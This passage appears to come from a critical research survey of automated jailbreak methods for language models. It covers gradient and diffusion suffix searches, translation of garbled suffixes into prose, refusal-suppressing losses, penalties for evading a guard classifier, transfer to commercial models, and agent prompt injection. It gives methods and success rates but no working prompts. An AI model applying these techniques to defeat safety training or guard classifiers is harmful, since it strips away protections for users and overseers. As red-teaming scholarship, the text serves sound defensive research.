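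where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ a simple fixed one. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the regions close to the fixed distribution, so that an attacker can later draw a random point from it and decode a new suffix without any gradient search. What the decoder preserves is the pattern of past successes, and its suffixes will be readable only if those were.

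## Experiments that rewrite garbled suffixes or search for readable ones directly

ASETF's later version and LARGO turn optimized vectors into text. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead start from a finished, garbled suffix and ask an ordinary language model what it means. They had noticed that replies often draw on parts of the suffix. For example, one suffix for Llama 2 13B mentioned Scotland, and the model's replies included a promise to give the harmful answer and then an explanation of Scotland. If a suffix contains instructions that models can partly interpret, a clearer wording might work better and on more models.

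### From a garbled suffix to ordinary prose

The method has two stages. First, a translator model is given the request and the suffix, is told that the suffix makes another model comply, and lists what each part of the suffix might mean. It then uses this list to rewrite the request and suffix as a prompt in ordinary prose. It writes ten versions, and the attack succeeds if any of them works. The translator needs no extra training and no feedback from the target. Translation lowered the average perplexity from about 2,000 to about 14, as measured with Llama 2 7B.

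The main test used 200 HarmBench requests and seven commercial models that have since been superseded. The attacker saw only text replies and could send at most ten prompts per request. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. Llama 3.1 8B was the translator and also the attacking model in TAP, the best rival method, where it wrote jailbreak prompts and refined them using the target's replies. For the untranslated attack, Li and colleagues used ten different universal suffixes from an improved version of GCG.

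| Target | Request alone | Garbled suffixes | TAP | Translated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5% | 91.5% | 50.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4 | 7.0% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.5% | 25.5% | 39.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 61.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 25.5% | 39.0% | 57.5% |
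| Average | 9.6% | 42.6% | 46.5% | 81.8% |

Translation added little on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the gibberish already worked, and a great deal on GPT-4 Turbo.

### How much comes from the suffix

Besides basic translation, the full method joins a second universal suffix to the first and rephrases the request before translating it.

| Version | Average success on the seven models |
|---|---|
| Garbled suffixes, untranslated | 42.6% |
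| Basic translation of one suffix | 61.8% |
| Two suffixes joined, then translated | 68.3% |
| The same, with the request rephrased first | 81.8% |
| The full method without the interpretation stage | 76.8% |

The rephrasing accounts for 13.5 points, about a third of the total gain over gibberish, and uses no suffix. The translator rewrites the harmful request to avoid a refusal, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. The obvious control would be to send ten such rewrites to each target without a suffix. Li and colleagues had already written the instructions for this, but their ablation study doesn't include it.

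The choice of translator also matters a lot. Prompts with Vicuna 13B's own suffix succeeded on 29.5% of requests to GPT-4o mini when Vicuna translated them, and on 46.5% when Llama 3.1 8B did. The suffix was the same, so the extra 17 points must come from Llama's translation. Llama may have understood the suffix better or just written more persuasive requests.

There is also good evidence that the suffix matters. With Llama 3.1 8B as translator and GPT-4o mini as target, five suffixes made on Llama 3.1 8B gave success rates from 42.5% to 65.5%. If the suffix made no difference, the highest and lowest of five tests this size would typically differ by about 8 points, so the 23-point difference is hard to explain by chance. TAP's lower success rate is further evidence. With the same attacking model and the same limit of ten prompts, TAP reached 46.5%, compared with 61.8% for basic translation.

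The spread can't show whether the gradient search put anything useful into the suffix. A garbled string might help just by leading the translator to use an odd style or format, and some of these will work better than others. As with ASETF, the experiment lacks a control that translates random input, though here the control could instead use suffixes that had failed on their own source model.

The interpretations are weak evidence of what the suffixes mean, because the instructions invite the translator to guess freely and nobody checked its guesses against the source model's behaviour. Removing the interpretation stage lowered the result by only 5 points, but the suffix may contribute more than that, because the translator still sees it in the second stage.

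One small experiment hardly uses the translator. Li and colleagues took a few rules about tone and style from a translated suffix and added them to the handwritten template from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Success rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the rules help when a person pastes them into a different prompt, at least on GPT-4 Turbo. But the experiment didn't test other arbitrary style rules, which might have helped as much.

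I think the suffix does contribute, and a capable rewriter probably contributes at least as much. The 61.8% for basic translation is also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues picked the suffix that had done best against GPT-4o mini, one of the seven targets, on the same set of requests. The chosen suffix scored 65.5% on that target, while the five suffixes averaged 53.9%.

### AutoDAN writes the suffix one token at a time

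Translation makes a garbled suffix readable after the search. The alternative is to reward readability during the search. Adding a perplexity term to GCG does this poorly because GCG edits a fixed-length string, and changing an early word can make everything after it incoherent.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, build the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes. For the next position $i$, their method gives every token $v$ a rough score,

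$$-w_1\, g_{i,v} + \log p(v \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

where $g_{i,v}$ is the same derivative that GCG uses. The first part favours tokens that should make the wanted opening $y$ more likely, and the second favours tokens that read naturally. The 512 best candidates then get an exact score,

$$w_2 \log p(y \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, v) + \log p(v \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

The method draws a token at random, favoring those with higher scores, and repeats both steps until the same candidate ranks first twice. This takes about four rounds. It then fixes that token and moves on to the next position.

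Adding the two logarithms gives the attack more influence over the next token where several tokens are plausible. With $w_2 = 100$, the setting in the main experiments, a token that raises the opening's probability by 1% of its value gains one point. Suppose that "with" has a 10% chance of coming next and "using" 8%. Their fluency scores are −2.30 and −2.53, so one extra point puts "using" ahead. But after "by inject", the continuation "ing" might have a probability of 98%, and a token with a probability of 0.1% would have to raise the opening's probability by about 7% to overtake it.

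On Vicuna 7B, Zhu and colleagues optimized a universal suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 25 others, using phrase matching:

| Method | Success on unseen requests | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4% | 287,884 |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 86.9% | 1,143 |
| AutoDAN | 88.0% | 12 |

AutoDAN gave up about 8 points to GCG for text that reads more smoothly than most real users' prompts, whose median perplexity was 126. With only one training request, it did much better than GCG on new ones, at 77.6% against 44.0%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that readable suffixes generalize better from little data. That holds on Vicuna, but on Guanaco the penalized GCG was slightly ahead of AutoDAN, and on Pythia plain GCG was. (Pythia answered 84% of the requests with no suffix, so its results say little either way.)

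AutoDAN's suffixes also transferred better than GCG's. With Vicuna as the only source model, they got GPT-3.5 to comply 66.1% of the time and GPT-4 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. These figures come from phrase matching, which overcounts successes. In a separate check of 200 replies per model, phrase matching classed 73.0% of GPT-3.5's replies as successes, compared with 56.8% for human labelers. For GPT-4, the rates were 23.5% and 10.5%.

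Many of the suffixes resemble jailbreaks people had written by hand. Some move the request into fiction, a foreign language or program code, and others add detailed instructions about format. The search had no examples of these tricks and found them because they are fluent and make the opening more likely. This is the best evidence in these papers that a search can find some readable strategies without human examples.

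### The price of fluency on Llama 2

On Vicuna, fluency is cheap. Llama 2 7B Chat resists more, and there Zhu and colleagues had to raise the weight on the attack. They optimized each suffix on one request, tested it on 25 others, and used GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Success on unseen requests | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, $w_2 = 70$ | 10.4% | 197 |
| AutoDAN, $w_2 = 100$ | 11.3% | 225 |
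| AutoDAN, $w_2 = 150$ | 35.0% | 769 |
| GCG | 11.7% | 338,283 |

Going from 100 to 150 tripled both the success rate and the perplexity. At a perplexity of 769, the text is much less garbled than GCG's, but it no longer reads like ordinary prose. The comparison with GCG is shaky. The paper describes the results as averages of ten training runs, but GCG's success rate on its own training requests has a mean of 33.3% and a standard deviation of 57.7, exactly what one success in three runs would give.

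Suffixes optimized on several requests did worse on Llama 2 than those optimized on one. Zhu and colleagues found this surprising and suspected a fault in their implementation, so the results may understate how well the method works on Llama 2.

### The other AutoDAN

A second attack called AutoDAN appeared in the same month. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm and no gradients. It starts from a long handwritten jailbreak and has a language model produce many variants. It scores each variant by how likely the attacked model is to begin its reply with the wanted words, then keeps the best variants and swaps sentences among the others. It also replaces words with near-synonyms that have appeared in high-scoring variants. The objective has no fluency term, but the text stays readable because the starting text was readable and the permitted edits rarely spoil it.

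On Llama 2 7B, this version, at a perplexity of 54, succeeded on 60.8% of AdvBench requests by phrase matching, compared with 45.4% for GCG. A GPT-based check of whether the replies answered the question gave 65.6% and 43.1%. The handwritten jailbreak alone succeeded 2.3% of the time, so most of the successes depended on the search. The starting text also mattered. In the ablations, the simplest version of the algorithm reached 41.5% when it began from the jailbreak and 27.3% from a plain instruction of similar length.

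Liu and colleagues produce prompts that are both fluent and successful on Llama 2, which Zhu and colleagues could not do, but their method requires a person to write a suitable jailbreak first. Their prompts are also variations on one theme. The handwritten jailbreak accounts for part of their transfer results. Prompts optimized on Llama 2 worked on 72.9% of requests to Vicuna, but the unmodified jailbreak already worked on 34.2%.

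### AdvPrompter trains a model to write suffixes

Both AutoDANs have to run a new search for each new suffix. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, train a language model to write a suffix directly from the request. For each training request, they want a suffix with a low value of

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i} \log p_{\text{base}}(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

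The first sum is the usual attack loss, with more weight on the first words of the reply. The second measures fluency according to an ordinary base model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Training alternates between searching for suffixes and imitating them. In the search, the writer, a copy of Llama 2 7B without chat training, proposes 48 candidates for the next token, and the target model's probabilities determine which partial suffixes are kept. The writer then trains on the suffixes found, which improves its next proposals. The search never uses the target's gradients. Paulus and colleagues argue that gradients are of little use when the text has to make sense, because fluency already rules out most tokens.

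They trained on 60% of AdvBench and tested on 104 other requests. These are the phrase-matching results for three of the six targets:

| Target | First suffix | Best of ten | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 7.7% | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B, writer first trained on attacks against Vicuna 13B | 12.5% | 46.1% | 159 |

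Llama 2 again shows the trade-off between fluency and effectiveness, since training the suffix-writing model against an easier model first raised both the success rate and the perplexity. Much of the method's success comes from making many attempts, which take little compute once the suffix-writing model is trained. Even the untrained model did better with more attempts. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that varied suffixes help in general. It is also a reason to doubt that training alone explains the best-of-ten success rates.

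With StrongREJECT as the judge, AdvPrompter's best-of-ten score on Vicuna fell to 72.8%, just ahead of 71.7% for Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN. On a single try, AdvPrompter scored 22.7% and AutoDAN scored 51.7%. The paper says the stricter judge leaves the order of the methods unchanged, but this is true only for ten tries. On Mistral, AdvPrompter had the highest first-try score when judged by phrase matching, but it scored below GCG when judged by StrongREJECT.

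Some of the false successes came from suffixes that changed the question. In one example, the suffix turned a request for help cyberbullying someone into a request for words to watch out for, and the target model gave harmless advice on recognizing cyberbullying. The fluency term can't prevent this because a harmless continuation is often the most natural one.

A model that generates attacks quickly is also useful for defence. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 attack prompts and fine-tuned the target models to refuse them. The best-of-six attack success rate fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. When they then trained the attack model further against the defended models, the attack recovered to about a third of its original effectiveness. The low rates therefore mostly reflect resistance to an attack model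 that hadn't yet been trained against the defended models.

Li and colleagues compared their translated prompts with AdvPrompter and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN on 104 AdvBench requests. They report average success rates of 94.4%, 52.4% and 42.1% respectively across six models, with the widest gap on Llama 2 7B, at 93.3% against 3.8% and 1.9%. The AdvPrompter and AutoDAN suffixes were made for Vicuna 13B, so their results measure transfer, not how well the methods work when they target Llama 2 directly. Li and colleagues' rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, is also newer and more capable than the Llama 2 model that AdvPrompter uses to write suffixes, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rewriter.

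### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion

The most recent of these methods, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), goes back to changing tokens anywhere in the text, as GCG does. It replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The model's suggestions therefore tend to fit the text after a gap as well as the text before it.

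The attack begins with 80 blanks and optimizes the whole prompt, not just a suffix. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a quarter of the positions at random and ask the diffusion model for its 32 likeliest tokens at each.
2. Draw a tenth of the resulting 640 candidates.
3. Have the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks in each candidate with a quick draft, because the target can't read text with blanks in it.
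4. Score the completed drafts and keep the best substitution.

The score is

$$\mathcal{L} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}},$$

where the second term penalizes text that the target finds improbable and the optional third term penalizes text that a separate safety classifier would flag. Since the terms have different scales, the method first rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 within the batch.

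The search continues after the target model begins its reply with exactly the wanted opening. It generates full replies, which a Qwen model grades for harmfulness, and collects at least eight prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then picks one of them as the final result.

Turbal and colleagues tested 48 requests from JailbreakBench with a limit of one hour per attack. The AutoDAN here is the genetic one.

| Target | Request alone | GCG | AutoDAN | Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | Its perplexity |
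|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% | 78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0% | 70.8% | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.2% | 68.8% | 91.7% | 97.9% | 105 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 77.1% | 95.8% | 100% | 44 |

The lead is very large on the two Llama models, where the next best attack, another diffusion method, had success rates of only 22.9% and 29.2%. On Qwen, AutoDAN's replies scored slightly higher on StrongREJECT, at 0.81 against 0.78, so the higher success rate didn't mean more useful answers.

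Some of the new method's lead comes from the test conditions. To save memory, the targets ran with their weights rounded to four bits, which seems to hurt GCG badly. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests at normal precision and on none at four bits. The new method also selects its final prompt by grading complete replies. Turbal and colleagues tried five ways of choosing that prompt and got success rates between 83% and 92% on Llama 3 8B. All five chose from prompts that the Qwen judge had already graded, so how well the method works without any grading is unknown.

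On Llama 3 8B, the diffusion method's readable prompts reached an average minimum loss of 0.073, compared with 0.288 for GCG's gibberish, which had no fluency constraint. In principle, a search without that constraint should do at least as well, so GCG evidently missed good solutions. This fits the idea that searching within fluent text works better. But GCG had to leave the request intact, while the diffusion method could reword it, and a reworded request may be much easier to get past the model.

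Removing the fluency penalty ($\beta = 0$) raised perplexity from 78 to 949, so the diffusion model's suggestions alone don't keep the text natural when the search keeps choosing whichever one helps the attack most. Turbal and colleagues report the success rate of those prompts only after a perplexity filter had removed most of them. Without the unfiltered rate, the ablation doesn't show whether the penalty weakened the attack, strengthened it or had no effect.

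## Tests of suffixes on models they were not made for

An attacker who targets a commercial chatbot has to make the suffix on a downloadable model, so the attack works only if the suffix transfers.

### The original transfer results

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their main transfer test. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and the third from a run that added Guanaco 7B and 13B. All the runs used 25 requests and 500 steps. The researchers then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models, which their developers have long since retired. The success rates, in percent, were:

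| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
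| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The rates in the last row are high because each request got up to four tries. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%.) For PaLM 2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. No single short suffix worked on more than half of the requests to any of the five models.

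With the Guanaco models added to the search, the success rate rose a great deal on Claude 1 and somewhat on GPT-3.5, but fell by five points on GPT-4. This is weak evidence about the value of extra source models, because it compares one suffix with the better of two, and another run on the same models might have produced a quite different suffix. Joining the suffixes also had mixed effects. GPT-4 often could not interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

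Many of the failures on GPT-3.5 were narrow. One of the researchers reworded the failed requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded with the suffix.

Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during the four-model run. In the first half, the loss fell steeply and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer got worse, which they thought might be overfitting to the source models. A low loss on the source is therefore a poor guide to transfer. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes made for Mistral 7B reached an average loss of 0.053, close to the minimum of zero, but none of them worked on the Gemma 2, 3 and 4 models tested.

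### Vicuna's training on ChatGPT replies

The suffixes did far better on the GPT models than on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copies than between independent models. A filter in Claude's chat interface may also have caused some of the failures by blocking certain prompts before they reached the model.

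The natural test is to train models to imitate Claude and see whether suffixes made on them work better on Claude. In the paper's partial version of this test, suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's replies transferred better than those from the other sources. But this result is an average over several commercial models, so it doesn't show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude.

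Later results are mixed. In *TAO-Attack*, a universal suffix made on Vicuna 7B worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. This fits the explanation that Vicuna's suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. But in *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo of 57% with GCG suffixes made on Llama 2 7B Chat and 47% with suffixes made on Llama 3 8B, and neither model was trained to imitate ChatGPT as Vicuna was. GPT-3.5 was apparently easy to attack with suffixes from many models, so Vicuna's training may have helped without being necessary.

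### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer much more widely. They made 63 GCG suffixes, three for each of 21 source models or groups of models, and used 13 open chat models in the main experiments. Two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling had gone through preference optimization for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven had learned mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies.

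When the suffixes were made with the same source models that Zou and colleagues used, they transferred to some extent to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one of the Starling models, the average gain over the bare request was zero. The suffixes also failed on OpenChat 3.5, which had not been trained with preference optimization, so such training doesn't fully explain the failures.

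Meade and colleagues also ran the search on the six preference-optimized models, which are tougher to attack, and again found no consistent transfer. They made suffixes on these models singly and in pairs from the same family. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence about transfer, however, because the search had hardly worked on the 13B model itself. Its three suffixes succeeded on an average of 4% of the requests used to make them. Two of the three never drew a harmful reply, so the third can have worked on only about 3 of the 25 requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with Llama 3 8B, where GCG succeeded on 5% of requests when run directly on the model, compared with 77% on Mistral. The Mistral suffixes that failed on Gemma are better evidence about transfer, since the search had clearly worked on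 Mistral.

Meade and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on training methods. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on replies written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of unsafe requests across five test sets, compared with none for the Chat model. Yet GCG broke it within the first few steps, whereas the Chat model was slow and difficult to attack. Another version, fine-tuned on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, gave harmful replies to 2.1% of unsafe requests without suffixes and was easy to attack with suffixes made on other models. A model can evidently learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without becoming robust to suffixes.

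### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies measured different things, and nearly every difference made transfer look better in the first and worse in the second:

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New models | five commercial models and several open ones | open models, six of them preference-optimized |
| Suffixes | the best one, or any of four | average of three per source |
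| Requests | 388 new ones | the 25 used in the search |
| Judge | phrase matching | Llama Guard |
| Measure | success rate | gain over the request with no suffix |

The number of suffixes alone can make a large difference. If three suffixes work on 60%, 6% and 0% of requests, the best one scores 60% but the average is 22%. Testing suffixes on the requests used to make them should raise their success rate, so the choice of requests can't explain why Meade and colleagues found less transfer.

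Another difference is the system prompt. Meade and colleagues ran Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat with a long prompt that told the model to avoid harmful content. This could be why OpenChat resisted, but it can't explain why Gemma did, since Gemma had no system prompt.

The results mostly agree where the tests overlap. Using phrase matching, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, a preference-optimized model. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but OpenAI had learned of the attack before Zou and colleagues published it and may have changed the model since.

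Meade and colleagues argue that most GCG runs don't find a transferable suffix, and that a suffix which works on some new models usually fails on most others. They don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, and both claims are compatible with the original table. The evidence counts against calling the suffixes "universal" and against expecting a single run to produce one that works on every model.

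### Choosing one suffix out of fifty

If good suffixes are rare, an attacker could make many and keep the best. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, made 50 GCG suffixes on each of five open models. They used a single request to make each suffix, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests.

On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama 3 8B, the two rates were 2% and 18%. Even a randomly chosen suffix did better on the whole set, on average, than the suffixes did on their own requests. This would be impossible if each search had found the best suffix for its request. GCG evidently tends to stop at poor solutions, and a few runs happen to do much better. The request matters as well as luck, since some requests consistently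 produced better suffixes than others over ten restarts.

Choosing the best suffix also raised transfer between open models. The highest rate rose from 22% to 82% on Mistral 7B v0.2 and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target, using the target's replies to the same 50 requests. A real attacker would need 2,500 replies to make that choice, and the chosen suffix would probably do a little worse on new requests.

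Fewer than a tenth of the suffixes were this general. If exactly one in ten were, a batch of three would have a 27% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 50 would have a more than 99% chance. An average over three suffixes and a maximum over 50 can therefore seem to contradict each other even when both come from the same search. Transfer to the Llama models remained low in both studies.

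### A search objective that includes refusal

Huang and colleagues suspected that the general suffixes worked by switching off refusal as such, and designed a loss, called IRIS, that rewards this directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(s) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid x, s) + \beta \sum_{h} (r \cdot h)^2 .$$

Here $r$ is the refusal direction, and the sum runs over the activations $h$ at the last input token in every layer. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.75. This loss directly penalizes the component of the activation along the refusal direction, unlike RAID's refusal loss. The target reply $y$ also differs, replacing a stock opening with what the model writes in answer to the request when the researchers erase the refusal direction from its activations.

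Adding IRIS to GCG on Llama 3 8B raised success on that model from 2% to 58%. The refusal term accounted for most of the gain, since the rate was already 50% with the stock opening. The same suffixes, each used on the request it was made for, also transferred better to other models. Success rose from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on Mistral 7B v0.2, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama 2.

Huang and colleagues tested the commercial models, which have also since been superseded, on 50 new requests, using the best single suffix from Llama 3 8B and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. AutoDAN here is the genetic version that starts from a handwritten jailbreak.

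| Attack made on Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The abstract reports the results in the bottom row, but much of that success comes from AutoDAN, which reached 56% on GPT-4o without the new loss. IRIS raised the success rate of both methods on GPT-4o by 20 percentage points. A suffix found without starting from human-written text reached 22% on GPT-4o.

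On the newer targets, making more suffixes worked less well than using a better loss. Huang and colleagues tried all 50 plain GCG suffixes on every request and succeeded on one request out of 50 with GPT-4o and none with the reasoning model o3-mini. A single prompt from AutoDAN with IRIS worked on 66% of requests to o3-mini. Results also depended on the requests. With GPT-4o, the same method succeeded on 76% of these requests but 56% of those in HarmBench.

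### What the wanted opening demands

Yang and colleagues also attribute poor transfer to the loss, but for a different reason. GCG's loss penalizes any departure from a fixed opening. A model that has stopped refusing might still begin with "To make..." rather than "Sure, here is how to make...", or put its first heading in bold. The search then goes partly toward forcing the target's wording and format, and models differ in how they usually word and format an answer.

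They split the loss into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pattern}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{tail}} .$$

The first is the extra loss from requiring the stock opening instead of the one the model would actually use. The second covers the few tokens that determine whether the model complies, and the third covers the tokens after them. Suppose a model gives each of two decisive tokens a probability of 90% and a later line break a probability of 5%. The decisive tokens together add about 0.2 to the loss and the line break adds 3.0, so the search will mostly try to make the line break more likely.

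Yang and colleagues remove the pattern term by adding a plain instruction to the request that tells the model how to start its reply. To remove the tail term, they compute the loss on only the first two tokens of the opening. They also put the optimized text, 100 tokens long, before the request instead of after it, because two tokens were not enough to guide the search for a suffix. They optimized on 20 HarmBench requests, tested on the standard set of 200, and averaged three runs. With Llama 3 8B as the source, the success rates by HarmBench's classifier were:

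| Tested model | GCG | Opening stated in the request | Opening stated, loss on two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (source) | 31.5% | 51.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
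| Average of the seven new models | 18.4% | 44.8% | 50.3% |

Most of the average gain comes from the instruction, which is ordinary English that any attacker could write. The shorter loss mainly helps on the source model and on resistant targets such as Llama 2. Without the instruction, the shorter loss lowered the average to 14.1%. With Llama 2 as the source, adding the instruction raised the average from 20.5% to 49.3%, and also shortening the loss made almost no difference.

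Yang and colleagues don't report how often the instruction works without any optimized text. It probably wouldn't work often on GPT-3.5, where a similar instruction succeeded on 5.7% of requests in the table from Zou and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues' instruction is longer and also supplies the start of a first step, and its effect on weaker models such as Vicuna could be much larger. Until someone tests the instruction alone, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from transfer of the optimized text.

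The attack's success still depends heavily on how well defended the target is. It works about as well on Qwen2 and Vicuna as on the model it was made for, but poorly on GPT-4 and Gemma. Success also varies with the requests. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same optimized text succeeded on 85% of a sample from AIR-Bench, a set of requests based on regulations and company policies, but on 11% of a set of harmful questions collected from real attacks.

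The usual practice of placing all the tokens at the end of the request may also limit the search. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at each possible position in 50 requests and ran 100 GCG steps per position on Llama 2 7B. The end was never the position with the lowest loss. However, the experiment measured loss on the source model, and a lower loss there does not necessarily improve transfer.

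### Many short searches instead of a long one

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, keep GCG's steps but spend them differently. Their method, BOSS, starts from the same problem that Huang and colleagues had found, namely that one long run often ends in a poor place:

1. Run ten separate searches of 30 steps each.
2. Pick the four most promising suffixes and continue each for 50 steps.
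3. Choose the final suffix from all 14 results.

This adds up to the usual 500 steps. To choose among the suffixes, the method first counts the training requests on which each suffix's loss is below a threshold. Among the suffixes that do well on this count, it prefers those with a low average loss, both on all the requests and on the hardest half. It doesn't rank by average loss alone because a suffix can lower its average by improving further on requests that it already breaks. The method doesn't use the target models to make this choice.

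With Llama 2 7B as the source model, BOSS raised the reported average success rate on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%, although its seven individual rates average 68.7%. The largest gains were on GPT-3.5 Turbo (43.3% to 80.5%) and Yi 1.5 9B (49.8% to 82.2%). Vicuna hardly changed (73.8% to 75.0%), and Gemma 7B remained very resistant (5.8% to 7.2%). On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper's text calls Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 44.8% to 56.7%.

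The starting rate of 52.5% is much higher than the 20.5% that Yang and colleagues report for GCG from the same source, probably because Xiao and colleagues also state the desired opening of the response in the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' study, GCG reached 49.3% with that instruction, on a partly different set of targets. BOSS therefore improves on GCG combined with this instruction, so its final rates shouldn't be compared with those of plain GCG suffixes.

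The new selection rule seems to matter at least as much as the breadth. Transfer was 57.0% when Xiao and colleagues used the rule only to decide which searches to continue and chose the final suffix by average loss, compared with 66.6% when they used it only to choose the final suffix. They also report an increase from 43.1% to 63.4% with Yi as the source, but they describe the table's standard deviations as placeholders in the caption, so these figures are best treated as provisional.

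### Tests on newer models

Results on GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter models in most of these studies are a poor guide to newer systems. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested transferred GCG suffixes on harmful requests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The suffixes succeeded on 31.3% of requests to GPT-4.1, but direct requests with no attack succeeded on 16.3%, so the suffixes account for about half of that rate. On GPT-5, the suffixes and all the rival attacks failed every time. The rival attacks included TAP, which uses readable prompts, so GPT-5's resistance was not specific to gibberish. Only the paper's own methods succeeded on GPT-5, the better of them on 18.7% of requests.

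The choice of source models still matters for recent target models. *SALSA* compares generators trained on suffixes from earlier searches, and a rival generator's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models its training suffixes came from.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a wider range of recent models, but on a different problem. The targets were agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. The attack was a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent read. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, for example by sending an email. A program checked this from the state of the simulated environment, so no judge had to interpret a reply.

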